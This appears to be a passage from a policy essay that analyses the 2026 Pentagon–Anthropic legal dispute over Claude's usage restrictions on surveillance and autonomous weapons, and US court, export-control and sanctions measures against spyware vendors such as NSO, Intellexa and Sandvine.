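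How a company makes a change is also evidence, though weaker. Anthropic announced its 2025 and 2026 revisions about a month before they took effect, which gave customers and staff time to object, and it keeps superseded versions online so outsiders can compare the texts. Outsiders discovered OpenAI's 2024 change after it had happened. Profit alone doesn't settle whether a change was justified, because a rule that kept DARPA from securing open-source software was too broad whether or not OpenAI stood to earn money from changing it.

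The test works only on published text, so it can't detect exceptions that a developer grants in private. Outsiders learned that Claude Gov's policy allowed offensive cyber operations mainly because of a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

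## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That court case began because Anthropic would not drop two restrictions, and the government did much more in response than end a contract. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in an order and ruled for Anthropic. Neither side disputes most of the facts in her order. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a case about a closely related order and much the same events.

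### Two years of approval, then a demand

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA gave Claude the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with Anthropic, and in August GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's records contain no supply chain concern about the company before March 2026.

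The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions and kept only two. This concession has received less attention than its refusal to drop those two, but it matters just as much for judging how restrictions fare under pressure, because Anthropic made it in an ordinary negotiation with a large customer, before anyone had threatened the company.

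Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force without human control, given how grave a mistake could be.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy a city's location records today but lack the staff to study each resident's movements. Legislators had little reason to forbid such impractical analysis, but a model could do it. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

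On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum with a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he instructed officials to include "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. The department had already demanded this of one supplier, and the memo made it policy for all of them. The legal basis was ordinary, since any buyer can decide what terms it wants.

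Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

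Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs, and make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

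### What the government did, and under which law

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

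Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The determination relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect the military's most sensitive information systems, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

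| Instrument | Legal basis | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January memo requiring "any lawful use" | The Pentagon's freedom to set its contract terms | Neither court disturbed it |
| Threat to compel supply | Defense Production Act | Hegseth did not carry it out |
| President's order to all agencies | The post cited no statute | The California court found it retaliatory and barred agencies from applying it |
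| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | The California court held it unlawful |
| Supply chain risk designation | Section 3252 | The California court set it aside |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used law when it could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. That would have freed the Pentagon from Anthropic's terms, but it would not have stopped other agencies and contractors from buying Claude.

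In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, on the law firm Wiley's site, they told the California court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. They said defence contractors could keep using Claude for their other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. By then, contractors had already begun making plans based on Hegseth's post.

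### What it cost Anthropic

Federal agencies obeyed the president within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. Many of these offices did no work on weapons or surveillance, so their staff lost a tool over restrictions that would never have affected them.

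The effect spread to private customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they all stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars".

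These estimates are Anthropic's own and were never tested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, four weeks after they began. The government later cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. That is fair, but it also means nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared without a court's help, or whether it would have held out.

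The measures also affected companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Lin concluded that the government had meant to make an example of Anthropic, and wrote that a public example "by definition, operates by deterring third-party behavior". An injunction can restore a company's right to compete for contracts, but the memory of what happened may still deter its rivals.

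### The California ruling

To prove unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that it had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, and that this refusal was not speech.

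Lin rejected this largely because of the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a "master class in arrogance". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Anthropic's terms had contained the same two restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon granted security approvals and praised the product.

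The government could still have won by proving it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its lawyers undermined that argument by saying the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. Lin reasoned that if this were so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

The dates support the government's case somewhat more than Lin allowed. Hegseth threatened on 24 February to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the clause, two days before Amodei publicly refused, which suggests the contract term mattered a great deal. In an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges also identify Anthropic's refusal as the impetus. But the dispute had been in the newspapers since January, and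 a wish to end a contract doesn't explain why the ban extended to the State Department or to contractors' private business. The officials probably wanted both to get their clause and to punish a critic, and the second aim best explains why the measures went so far beyond the Pentagon.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the memo's mistaken claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model.

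The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found both substantive and procedural problems with the Pentagon's use of section 3252. The statute concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks. Openly insisting on a contract term, even an inconvenient one, is quite different.

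The statute also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth's papers stated that none were reasonably available but did not discuss any alternatives. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

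Lin concluded that the stated fear of sabotage was a pretext. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

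Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his own constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to contest the section 4713 exclusion there. It argued in that case too that the government's stated reasons were a pretext. According to the petition that Anthropic (2026) filed on 9 March, the section 4713 notice ordered the exclusion of its current and future covered products from government supply chains, including subcontracts, until the secretary decided otherwise in writing.

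On 8 April, the court declined to suspend the exclusion. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, the 2018 exclusion stayed in force all summer while the California injunction blocked the other measures.

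At the hearing in May, two of the three judges were sympathetic to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it remained unpredictable. Both points apply equally to Claude and the models that replaced it. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's.

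On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central holding that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
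|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Constitutional claims | Anthropic won on retaliation and due process | Anthropic lost |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

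The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile because the whole list describes hostile acts. Under that reading, the law would not cover an American company that states its terms openly.

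The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" neutral meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, quotes them as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "to decline to grant or allow". Under these meanings, a developer can meet the definition by controlling how its model works and declining to allow some of the customer's uses, because the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

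Henderson thought this reading defeated the statute's purpose. She argued from its text and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

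An ordinary licence shows why she was concerned. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software for 500 users, and the program locks out the 501st. The definition would offer the company little protection, because the company controls how the product operates and refuses a use the customer wants. The secretary would still have to find a national security risk before excluding the company.

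Henderson's reading is the more natural one, because "otherwise" usually signals that the last item in a list resembles the ones before it, and enforcing a published contract term is an odd fit for a list that begins with sabotage. The majority does have a textual argument. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, and "extract data" describes an act that could have any motive. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010.

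Different wording can't fully explain the conflict between the courts. The California court found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment and denied due process, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit "under the Supply Chain Security Act or the Constitution", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The California judge also reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which contain the angriest language and extend furthest beyond the military. But Hegseth signed both exclusions after the same negotiation and public quarrel, so the courts drew different conclusions about the same conduct.

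Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same judges or the full court. It argues in its petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California decision.

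The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though that is a small sample. The September ruling stands until the court acts. The government's appeal against the March injunction in California had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

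### What the Pentagon could get elsewhere

In July 2025 the Pentagon had made awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, so it had alternatives before the dispute began. OpenAI agreed its deal for classified work on the day of the deadline, and Google accepted "any lawful purpose" in April. Within about two months, the Pentagon had largely obtained from two of Anthropic's main competitors what Anthropic had refused.

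Some of those competitors' staff objected. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March and again in April, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Some Google employees were therefore defending Anthropic's position in court around the time Google gave it up.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, but the record suggests that they did not eliminate Anthropic's bargaining power. With a perfect substitute, the Pentagon would not have needed six months to switch or had reason to threaten to invoke the Defense Production Act. Michael was still trying to close a contract with Anthropic after OpenAI had signed. The government's interest in Mythos a few weeks later and the discount agreement that GSA announced with Anthropic in October suggest that a developer with a better model can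 win back some government business even after a public break.

But Anthropic's technical lead did not get it the contract it wanted. The Pentagon needed Claude in the short run, and Anthropic could have exploited this by threatening to leave abruptly. It offered an orderly departure instead. That was responsible, since soldiers were relying on Claude, but it also spared the Pentagon most of the disruption that refusing Anthropic's terms would have caused. Once competitors had accepted the clause, the Pentagon could wait for their models to catch up.

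Substitutes matter even more for the people the restrictions were meant to protect. Anthropic kept its two rules, and the Pentagon can't use Claude for domestic mass surveillance if it no longer uses Claude. Whether it can use another model instead depends on that developer's contract and on how the government interprets the law. A restriction that only one supplier holds protects that supplier's conscience and reputation much better than it protects the public, unless the supplier's refusal leads competitors to demand similar terms. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March shows that this can happen to a limited extent, though users and employees were also pressing the company.

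### Who should decide

The government's strongest argument is that it is democratically accountable, while Anthropic's executives were chosen only by people inside the company. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress can investigate both and cut off their funding.

Suppose the Pentagon wants software that selects among hundreds of incoming attack boats faster than a person could, and its lawyers conclude that this use is legal. If a supplier's contract forbids it, a private company has overruled every public official involved in the decision. Another supplier might set different limits, and commanders would have to learn a different rule for each program. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, its senior fellow for AI, argues that a company may refuse the military's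 business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The second argument is that a supplier that can withhold or alter an essential tool creates a reliability risk in war, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The Pentagon could point to two incidents. According to a declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack can't be expected to make that call. Later, in a conversation with a contractor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

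Lin gave little weight to either incident. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The company took no action over the operation, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. Still, the telephone call is the government's best evidence, if Michael described it accurately. Anthropic presumably meant its offer as flexibility, since the use would otherwise have been forbidden. But the offer would have left a company executive to approve or refuse a particular use of force at short notice, and the Pentagon had good reason to reject that.

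The simplest reply to the claim that Anthropic vetoed a military operation is that the Pentagon could have bought from another vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. A company that declines to sell something has not vetoed an operation, any more than a printer who turns down a job has censored the author. "Veto" fits better if the military can't do without the product, but then the government should make that case openly under the Defense Production Act, where it would have to treat Anthropic as essential. It can't easily argue at the same time that the product is too risky to use.

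The government had one good answer to this. Claude reached the military partly through other companies' products, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still find Claude inside a contractor's software. To remove it completely, the Pentagon needs some power over its suppliers' suppliers. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules can bar some subcontractors. Those rules have exceptions, including one for off-the-shelf commercial products, so a narrow order excluding Claude from military systems is better justified than the rest of the government's campaign. It would be better still if the government could issue it without labeling the supplier a security threat.

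Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He said the same of autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the Pentagon had no interest in either use, Anthropic's two restrictions would have constrained it very little.

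The most likely explanation for the dispute is that both sides cared about borderline cases. The Pentagon could sincerely reject "mass surveillance" and still want to use a model to analyze purchased location data. Anthropic's restriction would have let the company dispute whether that counted as mass surveillance, while an all-lawful-uses clause leaves the question to the government's lawyers. The accountability argument is weakest here, because voters and members of Congress can't hold officials responsible for a legal interpretation they have never seen.

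Congress could settle much of this dispute by legislating on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic would then have less reason to write its own rules, and the Pentagon could fairly say that elected representatives had decided the matter. Until then, the democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in refusing Anthropic's terms and keeping Claude out of its own systems, but it does not justify stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude or telling a defence contractor which software its accountants may buy.

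## Courts, export controls and sanctions

The US government punished several surveillance companies for supplying customers who abused their products before it punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions. WhatsApp also won its lawsuit against NSO. None of these penalties depended on whether the vendor was willing to enforce its own rules.

### Why WhatsApp could sue when victims mostly failed

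WhatsApp sued NSO in a California federal court in October 2019. NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to the devices of more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to Access Now. WhatsApp was in a much better position to sue than those people, who suffered the worst of the harm.

A claimant in a US court needs standing, which means an injury of its own that the court can remedy. People whose messages were stolen by spyware have such an injury, but their suits have mostly failed because US courts doubted that they should hear cases in which the vendor, the government using the spyware and usually the victim were all abroad.

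The best-known example is the case brought by journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation whose staff suffered at least 226 Pegasus infections in 2020 and 2021. They sued NSO in 2022. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that it belonged in another country's courts, but an appeals court revived it. The district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal. Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, lost a suit in Virginia because the courts there found that they had no jurisdiction over NSO.

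WhatsApp avoided most of these difficulties. It is a Californian company, NSO had sent the attacks through its servers, and WhatsApp engineers had spent time repairing the damage. NSO had also accepted WhatsApp's terms of service by opening accounts. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for, but an appeals court rejected this in 2021 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

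In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken the federal hacking statute, California's equivalent and its contract with WhatsApp. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, she also imposed evidentiary sanctions on NSO for refusing to hand over material she had ordered it to produce. Such sanctions limit what a party can argue, or settle disputed facts against it. They let the court proceed despite the secrecy that had protected vendors elsewhere.

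The contract ruling is encouraging for AI developers. WhatsApp's terms of service are similar to an acceptable-use policy, and WhatsApp won damages and an injunction. But it could also rely on the hacking statutes, because NSO had attacked WhatsApp's systems. When a police force breaks an AI developer's surveillance rule, it usually harms someone other than the developer, so the developer could rely only on the contract. As of 2024, no AI developer was known to have sued over a breach of its terms.

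### From $167 million to $4.4 million

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025) reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* that Hamilton ruled the punitive award excessive. US courts generally expect punitive damages to be less than ten times the compensation, and the jury's award was about 376 times. Hamilton reduced it to nine times the compensation, which brought the final judgment to $4,447,190.

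The reduction shows the main weakness of letting a platform sue for harm that fell mostly on its users. The compensation covered WhatsApp's own costs, but not harm to users such as the exposure of a journalist's sources. Because punitive damages were limited in proportion to compensation, the whole judgment depended on WhatsApp's smaller loss. NSO's chief executive told the jury that the company had lost $12 million in 2024. An award of $167 million might have bankrupted it, but it could probably survive paying $4.4 million.

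NSO found the injunction more alarming. In October 2025 Hamilton permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned her that this could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A month after the order, NSO argued that it also threatened the company's future work for the US government (Starks, 2025). Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal.

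Nearly a year after the injunction, researchers were still finding new Pegasus infections in Serbia. NSO may have exaggerated its dependence on WhatsApp, or it may have switched to other ways of infecting phones, which the order does not prohibit.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company was ignoring the order. A Meta security engineer declared that he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical signatures that Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Hamilton called WhatsApp's decision to withhold the details of its detection methods "a calculated risk".

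Hamilton's position is understandable, because a court can't punish a company based on signatures that nobody is allowed to examine. But WhatsApp also had a good reason for secrecy, since a vendor that learns how a platform detects its accounts can change those accounts to avoid detection. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. Courts can restrict sensitive evidence to the judge and a few lawyers, but a platform may not trust that arrangement when its opponent's business is breaking into phones. These problems make an injunction against a secretive company much harder to enforce than to obtain.

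NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Civil society groups filed briefs supporting WhatsApp in May 2026, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### How the government penalties work

The US government can act against a vendor without a lawsuit or a victim willing to sue. It has used four main tools against surveillance companies, each targeting something different that the companies depend on.

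The Commerce Department can add a foreign company to the Entity List if there is reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters then need a licence to send the company US goods, software or technology, and the government usually refuses one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), a committee from several departments adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Listing does not freeze the company's assets or forbid Americans to invest in it.

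Financial sanctions do both of those things. When the Treasury puts a person or company on its sanctions list, it freezes any property they have in the United States and bars Americans from doing business with them. Foreign banks often refuse them as well, for fear of losing access to dollars.

Visa bans apply to individuals. Since February 2024 the State Department has been able to refuse visas to people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse, and to their close relatives. In April 2024 it announced steps to restrict visas for 13 people, whom it did not name. A ban may matter a great deal to an executive with children at an American university, but it doesn't stop the company from selling spyware.

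The fourth tool, Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, restricts the government's own purchases. It bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. The second test gives vendors a commercial reason to choose foreign customers carefully, because a scandal abroad could end their sales to US agencies. But the agencies apply the test themselves, and a president can revoke the order at any time.

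### NSO, Candiru and Intellexa

The Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, a smaller Israeli spyware firm, on the Entity List in November 2021. Within weeks the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on roughly $500 million of debt. In 2022 L3Harris, an American defence contractor, dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO's lenders forced a change of ownership in 2023 that left one of the company's founders in control.

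The listing put more pressure on NSO's creditors and potential buyers than on the intelligence agencies using Pegasus, because an agency doesn't need an American export licence to renew a contract with an Israeli firm. By NSO's own count, its number of customers fell only slightly between 2021 and 2023.

Sale prices roughly show how much value a spyware vendor loses when it can't do business in the United States. A 2019 buyout valued NSO at about $1 billion. In 2025 American investors took control of it for tens of millions of dollars, and another American fund reportedly paid $30 million for Candiru's business. Paragon, which had stayed off the Entity List and had a US government contract, reportedly sold for at least $500 million in December 2024. NSO's listing can't explain the whole gap, because the company also had heavy debts, a lawsuit and a ruined reputation. Still, these prices could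 make investors wary of spyware companies that risk being listed.

The United States used more measures against Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware. The Commerce Department added several of the group's companies to its export restriction list in July 2023, and the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on seven people and several companies in two rounds in 2024.

American officials acknowledged in September 2024 that Intellexa had kept selling spyware after the first round of sanctions in March. Researchers had also found signs of likely new customers, including in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future later found that use of Predator seemed to have slowed in 2025, though governments still deployed it in several countries, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware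 maker Intellexa*. The slowdown is uncertain because Intellexa had changed how it named its domains and may have become harder to find.

Intellexa was well prepared for sanctions because it consisted of many companies in several countries, sold to governments that had little reason to enforce American rules, and could replace a sanctioned company with a new one. Sanctions probably raised its costs, but there is no public evidence that they made it more selective about its customers.

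### Sandvine leaves half its markets

Sandvine, a Canadian company, is the clearest case of a penalty changing what a vendor does. Its equipment uses deep packet inspection, which examines and sorts the traffic on a telecoms network. Most of its customers were telecoms operators that wanted to keep their networks running well. But the same equipment can block websites and redirect a person's browser to a page that installs spyware. Citizen Lab traced a 2023 attempt to infect an Egyptian opposition politician with Predator spyware through such a redirect.

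The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 for enabling mass web monitoring, censorship and attacks on activists and dissidents. Egypt was the most prominent customer in the case. Sandvine's products depended on American hardware, software and technology. The company also owed more than $500 million, so its lenders had a strong interest in getting it off the list quickly.

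Sandvine's lenders took over the company from its private equity owner. Sandvine replaced its leadership and promised to leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classed as non-democratic. By October 2024 it said it had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24. The government then removed it from the list, and Commerce official Matthew Borman called the case a "clear example" of how listing a company can change its conduct for the better, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

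Sandvine had earned about 45% of its 2023 revenue in the countries it had left or was leaving (Kovacevic, 2024, *Sandvine Corporation et al., CCAA*). It sought protection from its creditors on 7 November 2024, less than three weeks after its removal from the list. Neither NSO nor Microsoft is known to have given up a comparable share of its revenue when it dropped customers.

Another company might not respond in the same way. Sandvine still had a large business in democracies. A spyware vendor whose customers are mostly security agencies might have nothing left after a similar withdrawal, so it would have less reason to withdraw.

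### Has anyone checked?

The US government removed Sandvine from the Entity List while more than 40% of its promised withdrawals from countries were still unfinished. In *Proceed with caution* (2024), Access Now objected that changes to the list "should not be based on promises made in a press release". It asked for a probation period with public reports, and for Sandvine to name the governments it had dropped. The government said only that it would monitor the company closely.

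Sandvine's business passed to a new company, AppLogic Networks, in March 2025, while the old corporation remained to finish the country exits. In January 2026 AppLogic Networks announced that Sandvine had left "over 20 non-democracies" by the end of 2025. That is consistent with Sandvine having left all 24 countries, but doesn't establish that it did.

Sandvine's withdrawal from Egypt is still in dispute. Access Now's *From Sandvine to AppLogic Networks* (2026), published with an open letter from several rights groups and news organisations, criticised the company for not giving a transparent account of the withdrawal or engaging with Egyptian civil society. AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that Sandvine had left its Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025 and the others by the end of that year. It added that neither company does business in Egypt or "owns any hardware in that country".

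AppLogic's statement doesn't address the most important question, whether the machines still filter Egyptian traffic. A telecoms operator that bought Sandvine's equipment owns it, so the filtering could continue even if the statement is true. The machines would work less well over time without updates, but no outsider has shown that they have stopped working.

Outsiders could test this by repeating an earlier survey of Sandvine installations. Ron Deibert, director of The Citizen Lab, said in its *Empty Promises?* (2024) that he could see installations operating in "a number of very problematic countries". Comparing new results with those would give better evidence than any company statement, but no such comparison seems to be public.

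The company does face some supervision. AppLogic says Sandvine reports periodically to the US government on its commitments, but these reports aren't public. A court-appointed monitor was still filing reports on Sandvine's insolvency in January 2026, though a monitor is mainly concerned with creditors. AppLogic also joined the Global Network Initiative as a full member in November 2026, after a year as an observer. *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (Legorreta, 2026) repeats the company's commitment to democracies but does not mention any check of the exits.

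The lost revenue is the best public evidence that Sandvine left many of these markets, because a company seeking creditor protection has to account for its finances to a court. The promise is therefore broadly believable, but it remains unverified in the country that mattered most. AppLogic's more lasting reform may be a technical one, which requires customers to have a separate licence to use features such as redirecting and blocking. The company can now sell network management without the tools that the Egyptian authorities abused.

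### When governments change their minds

American policy on spyware changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The penalties had worked partly because vendors and their investors expected them to last.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American branch in September 2024. The following month, the government issued a stop-work order while it checked whether the deal complied with Biden's 2023 order. ICE lifted the stop-work order on 30 August 2025, as Poulson first reported in *ICE reactivated its $2 million contract with Israeli spyware firm Paragon*. The 2023 order remained in force.

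Between those dates, a Florida private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with a Virginia company, REDLattice. Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that this change of owners let ICE get around the 2023 order. The order was meant to address improper use by foreign governments as well as foreign control, and the sale doesn't change how Graphite had already been used. Its use against people in Italy had become public seven months before ICE revived the contract.

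ICE may have concluded that Paragon had dealt with the problem by ending its Italian contracts. ICE has not published its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the test carefully or at all. According to Access Now, ICE later told members of Congress that it had used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases. In July 2026 Senator Gary Peters was still asking the agency to explain the purchase.

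On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven people it had linked to Intellexa. One specialised in offshore companies, another owned the company with the distribution rights to Predator, and the third had been a top executive. The Treasury said they had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium", according to The Hacker News (2025).

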